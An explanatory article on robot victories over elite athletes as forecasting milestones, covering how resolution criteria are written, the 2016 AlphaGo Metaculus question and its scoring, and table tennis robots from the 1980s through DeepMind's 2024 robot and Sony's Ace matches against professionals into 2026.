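# Robot victories over elite athletes as milestones for forecasting AI progress

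## How a sports contest becomes a forecasting question

Contests between machines and strong human players have marked the progress of artificial intelligence for decades. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Physical sport came later, since a robot athlete has to perceive and move quickly as well as make good decisions. By early 2026, a table tennis robot built by Sony was beating most of the professionals it played, and other machines were competing in drone races and running half-marathons. People who forecast AI treat a robot's first win over a champion as a milestone, a dated event that marks what AI can do.

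People can argue for years over whether robots have reached human-level dexterity, but a match is easier to judge because it has a score. A match is only useful to a forecaster, though, if someone has written down in advance what would count as a win and against whom.

### The parts of a question

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine its answer. For a sports contest, they must specify the event, such as a robot winning a singles match, and the human threshold, which is the level of opponent the robot must beat. They must also specify the rules, the equipment, and how much help the robot may get from people or from cameras around the court. Finally, they must set a deadline and name a source that will settle the question, such as a federation's records or a newspaper report.

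*Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, a list that the research group AI Impacts drew up for surveys of AI researchers, includes beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets with a two-legged robot body. The event is the race, the threshold is the fastest human runners, and the conditions are the city streets and the two-legged body. The task has no deadline because the researchers surveyed give the date themselves.

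Metaculus, a website where thousands of people enter forecasts and receive scores for them, gives question writers a *QUESTION TEMPLATE* with places for a title, a paragraph of context, the resolution criteria, primary and secondary sources for the result, optional fine print and a closing date. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require the title to match the conditions underneath it. If a title describes a win over a tennis champion but the fine print counts a win over a retired champion in a single tie-break, people who read only the title will misunderstand the result.

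Precise criteria can also fail to capture what the question's writer intended. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which did not provide it. A sports question that depends on a federation's approval carries the same risk, since the federation may have no interest in certifying a robot. Writers can instead let a panel of judges decide, which *Long list of AI questions* calls a "resolution council". This avoids resolving the question on a bad technicality but introduces some subjectivity.

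### Surveys, platforms, markets and bets

Most forecasts of this kind come from four types of source, which express them differently. In an expert survey, researchers typically give the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. As Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains, a person who gives such a date expects to be too early about as often as too late. Some surveys also ask for a 90% interval, a span of years that should contain the true date nine times in ten.

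Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus take both yes/no questions and date questions. On a yes/no question, each user enters a probability, and the site publishes a combined probability with figures in brackets that show how much individual forecasters disagree. On a date question, users spread their probability over a span of time, and the site publishes a median date with a range that covers the middle half of the combined distribution. For example, one Metaculus forecast gave a median date of January 2033 for AI first defeating top human players at Poohsticks, the game of racing sticks under a bridge, with a range from December 2027 to July 2048.

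Probabilities for a series of deadlines give much the same information as a median date. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (last updated in June 2026), which collects figures from Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold, lists a 49% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030 and a 57% chance before 2031. These figures imply a median early in 2030.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% probability, and anyone who thinks that figure is wrong can profit by trading against it. Trading has to be easy for this to correct the price. Shortly after Donald Trump left office, the prediction market Polymarket gave him a 6% chance of being president again by the end of the following month. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) describes an attempt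 to bet against this, but the money had still not reached the site two days after it was sent.

Personal bets are cruder because they only put a bound on each person's estimate. If one person stakes $300 against another's $100 that no robot will beat a tennis champion before 2030, the first must think the chance of a robot win is below 25% and the second must think it is above. The first person's estimate could be 2% or 20%, and the second's could be 30% or 90%.

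### Occurrence and feasibility

An occurrence forecast is an estimate of when an event will happen, while a feasibility forecast is an estimate of when a well-resourced laboratory could make it happen if it chose to. Metaculus asks for occurrence forecasts, describing its questions as being about the occurrence of future events. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers for feasibility forecasts.

Suppose that in November 2029 a laboratory flies the world's twelfth-ranked badminton player to its own hall, where its robot wins 21–15, 21–12 under normal rules and without human help. One forecaster had been asked whether a robot would beat a top-twenty player at a public tournament before 1 January 2030. No tournament admitted a robot, so the answer is No, and a forecast of 5% looks good. Another forecaster had estimated that a well-funded laboratory would not be able to build a robot that could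 beat such a player until 2034. The match shows that the laboratory could do it by 2029, so that estimate was at least five years too late.

An event cannot happen before it is feasible, so a forecast of when it will occur should be no earlier than a forecast of when it will become feasible. The gap between the two depends on money, interest and scheduling. A Yes on an occurrence question is therefore evidence about both occurrence and feasibility, flukes and injuries aside, while a No may not be evidence about the technology at all. *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) was an occurrence question on Metaculus about a computer game at which DeepMind's AlphaStar had already reached a high level. It drew 154 forecasters and ran for four years. It resolved as "More than 30 Nov 2023", meaning that no qualifying win took place in that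 time, but this does not show whether a laboratory that tried could have managed one.

A question about a match can also resolve No because the human champion declines to play, however strong the machine is.

### Why forecasters like contests, and the first doubts

Besides a public score, a contest has an opponent who is trying to win. A laboratory that designs its own test may unintentionally favour its machine, whereas a good opponent looks for the machine's weaknesses and exploits them. Sports and board games also have long records of human times, rankings and grades with which to compare a newcomer. Go professionals hold ranks from 1 dan to 9 dan, so a win over a given player roughly indicates a machine's strength before anyone analyses the games. Contests can also attract many forecasters. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, the question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion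 Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, compared with an average of 160 for the site's older questions.

A laboratory may play only a handful of matches against top opponents, and chance affects the results. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that even the best team in a league may have only a 90% chance of beating the worst. A machine with a 40% chance of winning any single game against a champion will still win a best-of-five match about 32% of the time, but it will win five games out of five only about 1% of the time. Winning all five games is therefore much better evidence than a narrow win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* does not take even AlphaGo's defeat of the world's top-ranked player in May 2017 as proof that the program was the better player overall.

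Developers also stage many of these events. They choose the opponent, date and venue, and can wait until private trials go well, so the public record may include the wins and omit the earlier losses. The record may also leave out programs that did not compete. David Fotland, who wrote one of the successful early Go programs, told AI Impacts that data on early programs is poor because they did not enter tournaments and so had no ratings. And the opponent is not always as motivated as the theory requires. Google invited Fan Hui, the reigning European Go champion, to play AlphaGo, and according to Fortune (2016) he went easy on the program in the first game.

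### The Go question of December 2015

Adrian (2015), *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, is a Metaculus question about Go, posted on 22 December 2015, that shows most of these features. The human threshold was low for such a famous milestone, since any professional counted, even one ranked 1 dan. The title did not specify the conditions of play, such as a full-sized board or an even start, or whether "beat" meant winning one game or a match. The deadline was the end of 2016, but forecasting closed on 1 March of that year.

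Astral Codex Ten reports that the crowd's early forecast was about 30%. That was in line with expert opinion or somewhat more optimistic, since CNRS News, the magazine of the French national research agency, reported that people in AI had not expected such a win for about another ten years.

AlphaGo had already beaten a professional in October 2015, when it won five games to none against Fan Hui, a 2-dan player. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind held the news back until 27 January 2016, when, according to Wikipedia, it announced the result together with a paper in *Nature*. So for the first five weeks after the question was posed, forecasters were putting 30% on something a laboratory had done two months before they were asked. The win had settled the feasibility question, but the occurrence question about 2016 was still open,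 even to someone who knew about the match, because DeepMind would have to play a professional again that year.

After the announcement, the forecast rose to about 90%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the remaining 10% to a debate over whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count, though everyone agreed that a program able to beat him could probably beat other professionals in more official settings. A simpler objection is that the match took place in 2015, while the question, according to its title, was about 2016. Either objection meant that forecasters needed another match. Lee Sedol, who held the top rank of 9 dan, had agreed to play AlphaGo in Seoul in March for a $1 million prize.

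Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* records a final community forecast of 90% from 131 people, with individual forecasts ranging from 77% to 96%. On 12 March, AlphaGo won its third straight game against Lee, and with it the best-of-five series. Morris (2016) called the result decisive in *Google’s Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human*. The two played the remaining games, AlphaGo won 4–1, and Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 15 March.

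The crowd's final forecast was 90% and the event happened, but its score over the whole life of the question was slightly negative, at −4.4. On a yes/no question, Metaculus computes this "baseline" score by awarding 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) points to a forecast that put probability *p* on the true outcome, then averaging over the time the question was open. A permanent forecast of 50% earns zero. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% earns −74 and one of 90% earns +85. The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it, so the low scores before and the high scores after nearly cancel, and the crowd did about as well as a permanent 50% forecast. It interpreted the announcement correctly and had no way of knowing about it sooner.

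The Fan Hui games were also about three and a half months old when they became public, and AlphaGo had been improving since. One commenter on Good Judgment Open judged from those games that Lee was far stronger, doubted that the program would reach his level any time soon, and was willing to put the chance of Lee winning 5–0 at 65% to 75%. On a Go players' forum, in the thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poster said more accurately that nobody outside the project knew how fast AlphaGo was improving. Its growth might be constant, exponential or already flattening out, and the March match would be the next chance to find out. Good Judgment Open's crowd ended at 98% for AlphaGo, but forecasting there closed on 12 March, by which time the program had won the first two games.

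Forecasters may then have overcorrected in AlphaGo's favour. With AlphaGo ahead, the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%. Lee won the fourth game, with a move that Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) singles out as brilliant. A 25% forecast allows for such a win, so the result doesn't show that the forecasters judged badly.

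The Go case shows that a forecasting question about a robot athlete should state whether the date of the match or the date of the announcement counts. The two are easy to confuse even in hindsight. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten placed the Fan Hui match in 2016.

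## Robot table tennis from 1983 to Google DeepMind's amateur-level robot

Engineers have been building table tennis robots since the early 1980s. The rules are simple, and a single arm can cover most of the playing area. But the ball is fast, and its spin is hard to see. For most of that time, the robots played one another or had friendly rallies with people. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a robot in competitive matches against people it had not played before, and it won slightly under half of the matches.

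### Why the sport is hard for a machine

*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026), by Mukai, Adodin and colleagues at Sony, describes the physical demands of the game. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and spin at up to 1,000 radians per second, or about 160 turns per second. In fast exchanges, it often spends less than 0.25 seconds in the air between one player's shot and the other's. The average time between hits in matches between top players is 0.66 seconds.

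A table tennis table is 2.74 metres long, so a ball at 20 metres per second crosses it in about 0.14 seconds. In that time a robot has to find the ball in its camera images, predict where it will go, choose a stroke and swing. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second gets about eight pictures of the ball as it crosses, and the ball moves 33 centimetres between pictures.

Spin makes the prediction harder. A ball with topspin dips in flight and kicks forward off the table, while one with underspin floats and then drops towards the net when the receiver hits it. The receiver has to tilt the racket to compensate for the spin. People judge spin largely from the opponent's stroke, since the ball is almost featureless and turns too quickly for the eye to follow.

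Small errors in the stroke also matter. Mukai and colleagues calculated that, for a shot from two metres behind the net, an error of 0.003 radians (about a sixth of a degree) in the racket's tilt moves the landing point by 10 centimetres. The robot has to achieve this precision at high speed and repeat it almost immediately. The Sony team timed two players from a Japanese professional league in match rallies and found that each hit the ball about once a second, with a shortest gap of 0.67 seconds. The team therefore wanted a robot that could complete a full swing every 0.8 seconds with the racket moving at 20 metres per second. At that speed, air resistance on the racket is about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object. In earlier experiments, that force had been enough to make an industrial arm shut itself down.

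### The first contests and the first forecasts

John Billingsley, an engineer at Portsmouth Polytechnic in England, ran a contest called Micromouse in which small robots raced through a maze. At a conference in November 1981, someone asked what should follow once the maze had become easy, and he suggested robot ping-pong. He published the challenge in 1983, with a table only half a metre wide to keep the task feasible for amateur builders.

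A notice from 1982, listed in Robots and Systems' *Micromouse* (2011), gives 1986 as the date of the new robot table tennis competition. Billingsley (1985) recalls in *Alternative robotics* that he was "playing very safe" when he allowed five years for the first heat, and the robots were ready to meet after four. A trial meeting in January 1985 drew three machines, two bat mechanisms and a vision system, none of which really worked. Within two months, a new arm swiped at a ball on BBC television. Billingsley expected the ball's flight in the first proper contest, that summer, to be "erratic, to say the least".

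Some experts had thought even this was impossible. Billingsley said that the director of a British government robotics programme had declared games such as ping-pong clearly beyond robot technology.

Three years later, forecasts had become more optimistic. *Robots take up table tennis* (Verdon, 1988) described a championship in Switzerland at which a Swiss robot named Toughy beat Charlie, a Portsmouth machine that had cost less than $300, by 21–13. Organisers of a science festival in Edinburgh hoped that a Scottish robot would challenge Toughy and eventually the human world champion, Jiang Jialiang. Verdon reported that scientists thought robots would become unbeatable by humans, "perhaps in the next five years".

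The five-year forecast ran to 1993, but more than thirty years after that date the best research robots were still losing to good amateurs. The scientists had seen robots go from missing the ball to playing a scored game in three years, and they may have expected equally quick progress against people. But Toughy and Charlie played on a narrow table against opponents as limited as themselves, so a 21–13 score was very weak evidence of how either would do against a person. An account of the 1990 Robot Olympics on Robots and Systems also criticizes the table tennis championships for producing better ping-pong arms but little understanding of general problems such as perception and learning.

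### Andersson's robot and Omron's Forpheus

Russell Andersson built the most capable robot of the 1980s for his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and his work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Its cameras and processors estimated the ball's position, velocity and spin 60 times a second, according to the thesis abstract that Humphrey (1988) posted in *robot ping-pong player in Philadelphia*. An expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules written by people, used these estimates to plan a stroke early in the ball's flight and revised the plan as new measurements came in, even after the arm had begun to move. The robot played successfully against both human and machine opponents, according to the abstract.

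A library catalogue describes the robot in Andersson's *A robot ping-pong player* as the first that could play, "and even beat", human players. The claim is plausible because beating a weak player takes little skill, but it doesn't specify how good the human players were. A forecaster in 1988 could not have used it to tell whether robots were five or forty years from champion level.

Omron, a Japanese automation company, instead built Forpheus to keep rallies going. The robot, first shown in 2013, has an arm that hangs over the table and returns the ball where the person opposite can reach it. Guinness World Records later recognised it as the first robot table tennis tutor. A long rally with Forpheus shows that it can track and return a ball from a willing partner, but a competitive opponent would look for shots it couldn't return.

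### The KUKA film of 2014

In February 2014 the German robot manufacturer KUKA announced a contest between its Agilus arm and Timo Boll, a former world number one then ranked eighth. KUKA promised a "showdown" and told people to watch on 11 March to find out who had won (text reproduced in RoboticsTomorrow's *Timo Boll vs. KUKA Agilus Robot*, 2014). Tobe and Erripis (2014), in *Chess, Jeopardy and now… Ping Pong?*, wondered whether it would be another "Jeopardy moment", a reference to IBM's Watson computer beating two champions on the quiz show in 2011.

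KUKA released an advertisement in which the robot took a 6–0 lead and Boll recovered to win 11–9. Tobe and Erripis added an update saying that the robot's movements were real but the match was scripted and shot in multiple takes. KUKA (2014) had itself referred to an "elaborate film production" in a press release about the opening of its Shanghai factory, where the film was to premiere. It now describes the film as a marketing video.

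Some news outlets reported the score anyway. IBTimes UK's *Table Tennis Champ Timo Boll Beats World's Fastest Robot* described a comeback in which Boll studied the machine's technique and found its weaknesses, such as balls that clipped the net. The Independent's *Man v Robot* gave the same score and a similar story, but noted the heavy editing and said the match was unlikely to meet the sport's international rules. TIME's *Ping Pong Robots Still Looking for Their Deep Blue-Kasparov Moment* was more sceptical and cited a technology reporter's view that the match looked rigged to seem close.

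KUKA's scripted film did no harm to forecasts because Boll won, as everyone would have expected. But KUKA could have filmed a robot victory just as easily. If a forecasting question had asked whether a robot would beat a top-ten player before 2015, with a newspaper report as its source, such a film could have led to a resolution of Yes without anyone playing a match. A question's criteria can prevent this by requiring a full, refereed match that someone outside the company watches from start to finish.

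### How DeepMind's robot worked

By 2022 Google's researchers had trained a robot to keep up rallies of more than 300 hits with a cooperative person. The robot that DeepMind presented in August 2024 was meant to play full games against people it had never played before. DeepMind called it the first *learned* robot to do so at human level. That claim doesn't cover Andersson's robot, because he had written its rules by hand.

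The machine was a six-jointed industrial arm made by the Swiss company ABB and fitted with a racket. It stood on two motorised rails, a four-metre one that carried it from side to side and a two-metre one that carried it towards and away from the table. The six joints and two rails gave the robot eight independent movements. Mukai and colleagues later put the minimum for competitive shots at eight: three to position the racket, two to orient it, and three to control the speed and direction of the stroke. Two cameras beside the table recorded the ball 125 times a second, and a motion-capture system tracked the human player's racket.

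DeepMind divided control of the arm between two levels. The lower level consisted of 17 small neural networks, each trained for one skill, such as a forehand with topspin, a backhand aimed at a certain part of the table, or the return of a serve. Each network took in the recent positions of the ball and the arm and sent new speeds to the joints 50 times a second. The researchers first trained general forehand and backhand networks, then made specialised copies by changing the reward or the mix of balls in training.

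The higher level chose a skill once for each shot by the opponent. It first chose between forehand and backhand. If the incoming ball was a serve, it also estimated whether the ball had topspin or underspin. It then shortlisted skills and picked one, using a record of how each skill had performed on similar balls, including how often the return landed on the table, how fast it went and where it landed. Without such a record, a controller might choose a difficult shot that the arm usually missed.

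Training by trial and error takes far more strokes than a real arm could play, so the networks learned in a simulator. To decide which balls to simulate, the researchers started with about 2,600 real ones, recorded from play between people and from a ball-throwing machine, and noted each ball's initial position, speed and spin. They trained the networks on simulated copies of these balls and put them straight onto the real robot. People then played against it, and the balls they hit were added to the collection for the next round of simulation. As the robot improved, people hit harder shots at it, so the training became harder without anyone having to design it that way. The researchers repeated this cycle seven times for rallies and twice for serves, and finished with about 14,200 rally balls and 3,400 serves.

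The robot also adapted during a match. Each skill had a numerical preference, which rose when the skill worked against the current opponent and fell when it failed. If a player's low, spinning shots kept beating one forehand skill, the higher level would start choosing another. This helped only if one of the 17 skills could return the shot, because the networks did not learn during play.

### The matches against 29 people

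DeepMind tested the robot against 29 people, none of whom had played it before. A professional table tennis coach sorted them into four classes: beginner, intermediate, advanced and "advanced+", the last of which included tournament players. Each person played one match of three games. The robot could not serve, so the human served every point, and DeepMind adjusted the standard rules accordingly.

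The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, or 45%. The table gives the results by class, with the two advanced classes combined. Its last column is a 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying win rates reasonably compatible with the results of so few matches.

| Opponents | Matches | Robot wins | Win rate | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 | 7 | 100% | 65–100% |
| Intermediate | 11 | 6 | 55% | 28–79% |
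| Advanced and advanced+ | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% |

The split between classes is clear even with these small numbers, but the 55% is not precise. The robot may have been rather better or rather worse than the typical intermediate player. The overall figure of 45% is even less useful to a forecaster because it depends on whom DeepMind invited. If DeepMind had invited eleven beginners and seven advanced players instead of the reverse, the same win rates would have given the robot 17 wins out of 29, or 59%.

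Because of the serving rule, the robot never had the advantage a server normally has of choosing the spin and placement without having to react to a shot. It also never had to show that it could serve, a skill that human players of every class spend much of their practice time on.

Advanced players told the researchers that the robot was poor against underspin. The match data supported them, since the share of balls it returned successfully fell sharply as underspin increased. Underspin shots tend to stay low, and the robot had to avoid hitting the table with its racket. It also had trouble judging spin in the short time available. The robot struggled with very fast balls, because of delays in the system, and with very high ones.

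The players still enjoyed the matches. When DeepMind offered them extra time with the robot afterwards, 26 of the 29 accepted. Some of the stronger players thought it would be a livelier practice partner than a ball-throwing machine.

### Whether amateur play is "human level"

DeepMind described the result as "human level" play and, more carefully elsewhere, as "amateur human-level". "Human level" is defensible because people vary widely in skill at table tennis and most are amateurs. The robot's opponents were trying to win, and it beat all the beginners and about half of the intermediate players, which puts it well inside the human range. The robot also met the team's goal, which Barney Reed, a coach who worked on the project, said was to play at an intermediate level.

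The objection to calling the robot "human level" is that contests between people and machines have taught readers to take the phrase as a comparison with the best players. Deep Blue and AlphaGo became famous by beating champions, and chess programs could beat casual players decades before Deep Blue. A reader who saw only that phrase could easily assume that the robot was competitive with professionals, but it lost all 11 of its matches against advanced amateurs and tournament players.

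The study also measured only first meetings. An intermediate player who lost could have learned about the robot's trouble with underspin and planned a rematch around it. A human opponent of the same standard would have practised against underspin before then, but the robot would have needed more training. Its win rate against intermediate players who knew it well may therefore have been lower than 55%, though DeepMind did not test this.

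"Amateur level, below advanced players" is a fair description of the robot's skill, but "human level" alone is too vague for resolution criteria. Based on the same 29 matches, a question on whether a robot would reach human level at table tennis by the end of 2024 could have resolved Yes if the threshold was an intermediate player and No if it was a tournament player.

The matches also don't show how far the robot was from professional standard. More training might have improved its play against underspin, but Mukai and colleagues argue that no industrial robot on the market has the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals. They had designed their own arm, so they had an interest in saying this, but their measurements of professional play give the argument some support. If they are right, a forecast in 2024 of when a robot would beat a professional depended heavily on whether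 anyone would pay for a purpose-built machine. Sony was already working on one, called Ace.

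## Sony's Ace against elite and professional table tennis players

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, built Ace to play full matches, including serves, against trained competitors. In April 2025, Ace beat three of the five elite players it met and lost to both professionals. It beat a professional for the first time that December, and seven more between February and April 2026.

Sony tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete, so that it would have to win through its choice and control of shots. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that it would be "very easy" to build a robot that sucked in the ball and fired it back too fast for anyone to return.

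### Locating the ball

Nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second. Software finds the ball in each picture and calculates its three-dimensional position from where the cameras' lines of sight cross. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 centimetres between pictures, compared with 16 centimetres for the cameras on DeepMind's robot.

Ace's control system receives each measurement of the ball's position 10.2 milliseconds after the ball was there, according to Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. A fast ball travels about 20 centimetres in that time, or 7% of the length of the table.

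### Measuring spin

Spin had been one of the main weaknesses of DeepMind's robot, and Ace has a separate system to measure it. Ordinary cameras measure fast spin poorly. If a camera takes 200 pictures a second, a ball that turns 150 times a second makes three quarters of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as a quarter turn in the opposite direction.

*Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) describes Sony's solution for estimating spin, which uses three event cameras. An event camera sends a signal whenever the brightness at a pixel changes, timed to about a microsecond, instead of taking whole pictures. As the ball turns, the edges of the maker's printed logo trigger a trail of these signals.

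The camera needs a close view of the logo, so each unit has a telephoto lens with a field of view only 1.8 degrees wide. At three metres, that covers about 9 centimetres, slightly more than two balls side by side. Two small motorised mirrors keep the ball in view, using positions from the nine cameras and small corrections from the event camera's own image. The lens refocuses in about 3 milliseconds as the ball moves closer or further away. Because the mirrors follow the ball, most of the changes in brightness that the event camera records come from the ball's spin rather than its flight.

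Hu and colleagues estimate spin from the signals by testing candidate values. For each candidate, the software rotates every signal back by the amount the ball would have turned since a reference moment. If the ball is turning 100 times a second, the logo goes round once in 10 milliseconds and leaves a smear of signals across the ball's surface. A guess of 60 turns a second leaves the signals smeared, but a guess of 100 about the right axis lines up signals from the same edge of the logo and produces a sharp image. A sharp image has some very full patches and many empty ones, so the estimate is the spin ω that maximises Var(*I*(ω)), the variance in the number of signals across the map *I* of the ball's surface.

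This search takes about 37 milliseconds, roughly a quarter of the time a fast ball takes to cross the table. Hu and colleagues therefore used it to label recordings from a ball-throwing machine and from games with elite players, and trained a neural network on them to produce similar estimates faster. The network processes the last 15 milliseconds of signals in 3 milliseconds and produces 750 estimates a second. It also reports how uncertain each estimate is, so Ace can use whichever of the three units has the best view of the logo.

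The spin estimates are good but not exact. For the half of the estimates that the network was most confident about, the rate of spin differed from the slower method's answer by 8.8% on average and the axis by 6.4 degrees. Errors were larger for heavy spin, for which the team had fewer recordings. A hidden logo was rarely a problem, since over seven matches with elite players it was out of sight for more than half of the ball's flight in only 2.2% of cases.

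### Choosing and making a stroke

A neural network called a policy turns these measurements into arm movements. Sony trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. Training took place in a simulator, where rallies started from shots recorded in human play.

As in DeepMind's robot, a higher level picks a skill for each shot and the policy carries it out. Ace samples from its skills, partly so that opponents can't predict the next shot. The policy runs 1,000 times a second, so Ace can change a swing partway through. In one of the April 2025 matches, the ball clipped the net and Ace changed its stroke in time to return it.

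The arm has six rotating joints and stands on a stage that slides along two axes, which gives it eight independent movements. Its base is a cantilever, a beam supported at only one end, which can carry the arm's first joint out above the table so that the racket reaches the net without a longer, heavier arm. The design is symmetrical, with no separate forehand and backhand, and Ace starts each point with the racket pointing away from the table, ready to swing to either side. In tests by Mukai and colleagues, the arm made a full swing every 0.8 seconds and the racket reached 22 metres per second, slightly more than the 20 they had aimed for.

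At that speed the racket trails its commanded position by up to 12.8 centimetres, because the arm takes a few milliseconds to respond. An unexpected error of this size would make the robot miss the ball. But the delay is almost the same every time, so Mukai and colleagues measured it for each joint and built it into the simulator, where the policy could learn to allow for it.

Ace can also serve, unlike DeepMind's robot. A feeder puts the ball in a small cup next to the racket, and the arm tosses the ball up and hits it. For the 2025 matches, Sony found its serves with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. The algorithm searched in simulation for motions that gave the ball high speed and spin, and the team then tried them on the real arm.

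### April 2025

Sony's first published matches took place on an Olympic-sized court at the company's Tokyo headquarters, with two umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association. Ace played five elite players and two professionals. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the elite players each had more than ten years' experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week. The professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, were both active in the Japanese professional league.

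Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won seven of the 13 games in those matches. Ace lost both matches against the professionals and won only one of the seven games. These totals fit best-of-three matches against the elite players and best-of-five against the professionals. If that was the format, Ace lost one match against the professionals 3–0 and the other 3–1.

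Ace won seven of its 13 games against elite players, which is what one would expect from two evenly matched sides, so the phrase "outplaying elite players" in the title of Sony's *Nature* paper is accurate but a little generous. Ace's record was still far better than that of DeepMind's robot, which never beat an advanced player.

Ace scored 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs, according to the company's press release (Sony AI, 2026). It returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second. The heaviest spin in the sport is more than twice as fast, so this return rate is weak evidence of how well Ace would handle the hardest balls a professional can produce.

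People won most of their points against Ace with fast topspin shots, hit harder than their usual ones. Ace's winning shots were more varied and about as fast as the rest of its shots. This fits Spranger's aim of a robot that doesn't win through power. Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, watched Ace hit one ball in a way he hadn't thought possible, and said a person might now be able to learn it too.

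### December 2025

After the April matches, Sony set a target of beating a ranked professional by the time the *Nature* paper came out. It met that target some months early. In December, Ace played two professionals and two elite players who had not faced it before, and beat both elite players and one of the professionals.

Mayuka Taira was the professional who lost, according to Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). The other new professional that month was Kazuhiro Yoshimura, so he must have won. Taira's defeat was an official match with table tennis officials present, according to a photo caption in Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026). It was Ace's first match win against a professional. Sony later called it Ace's first "game" won against a professional, but Ace had already won a game against one in April.

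The three wins out of four count only matches against new opponents. Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, two elite players who had faced Ace before, also took part in December, but the press release does not include their results. Takenaka has both won and lost against Ace, and his account of how he won is one of the few descriptions of a weakness in the robot. He said Ace returned complicated spin when he served with complicated spin, but when he used a knuckle serve, which has almost no spin, it returned a plainer ball that he could attack with his next shot.

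Taira, by contrast, said that Ace showed no emotion, so she couldn't tell which shots it struggled with. An opponent who has played the robot several times can learn this from the results instead, as Takenaka seems to have done.

### February to April 2026

Sony then arranged nine sessions against eight professionals and published the results in *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026). Each session had one or more best-of-three matches, and the table's win rate is the share of matches Ace won. Men and women have separate world rankings.

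| Opponent | Sex | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Date in 2026 | Ace's win rate | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | F | 195 | None | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Maki Shiomi | F | 32 | None | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Daito Ono | M | 296 | 357 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Maki Shiomi | F | 32 | None | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Shunsuke Okano | M | 179 | 193 | 18 March | 100% | No |
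| Miyuu Kihara | F | 13 | 26 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | M | 99 | None | 25 March | 33.3% | Yes |
| Fumiya Igarashi | M | 211 | 223 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Miu Hirano | F | 5 | 31 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

The best-known opponent is Hirano, who won silver medals with the Japanese women's team at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics and reached fifth in the world in 2017. Ace won every match against her and against Kihara, whose current ranking of 26th was the highest of the eight.

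Ace did much better against women than against men. It won all of its matches in four of the five sessions with women and lost a quarter of them in the fifth. It won every match in one of its four sessions with men. Its clearest failure was against Ono, who won every match against it and whose best ranking, 296, is the lowest in the table. Two weeks later, Ace won every match against Okano, who ranks well above Ono.

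These percentages come from few matches. Sony lists about 50 games for the nine sessions, and a best-of-three match takes at least two games, so the average session had fewer than three matches. A rate of 50% may mean one win and one loss. Ono's style may have worked well against Ace, or Ace may have improved in the two weeks before it played Okano.

The first five sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires, which might have favored the robot, although they included Ace's only winless session. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, all of the robot's matches follow International Table Tennis Federation rules, but those rules require a two-point lead, and several games on Sony's list ended 11–10.

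### Seven professionals or eight

Sony has given two different totals for this period. In its own post, the company counts seven professionals beaten, which matches the eight names in the table if Ono is excluded. Mukai and colleagues write that Ace played nine professionals in the spring of 2026 and beat eight.

The second count is most likely of sessions. Ace won at least one match in eight of the nine sessions in the table, which would count Shiomi twice. There may also have been a ninth opponent, since Mukai and colleagues thank 13 professionals for playing against Ace, and one of them, Seiya Kishikawa, appears in none of the published results. But they cite Sony's post as the source for their total, and the post lists no match against him, so seven is the safer number.

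Including the earlier matches, Sony has published Ace's results against 12 professionals. Ace beat eight of them at least once but never beat Ando, Sone, Yoshimura or Ono.

### When the results became public

*Nature* published the paper on Ace on 22 April 2026 (23 April in Tokyo). The day before, Ace had won all its matches against Hirano, but the paper's results were a year old and suggested that it could compete with elite players but not beat professionals.

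Sony's press release of the same date included more recent results, from the December matches and from March, when Ace beat three new professionals at least once each. These were evidently Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, Ace's three opponents on 25 March. The release left out the internal sessions, including Ace's loss to Ono, so Ace appeared to have beaten every professional it met that month. Sony published the full table, with Ono in it, on 10 June.

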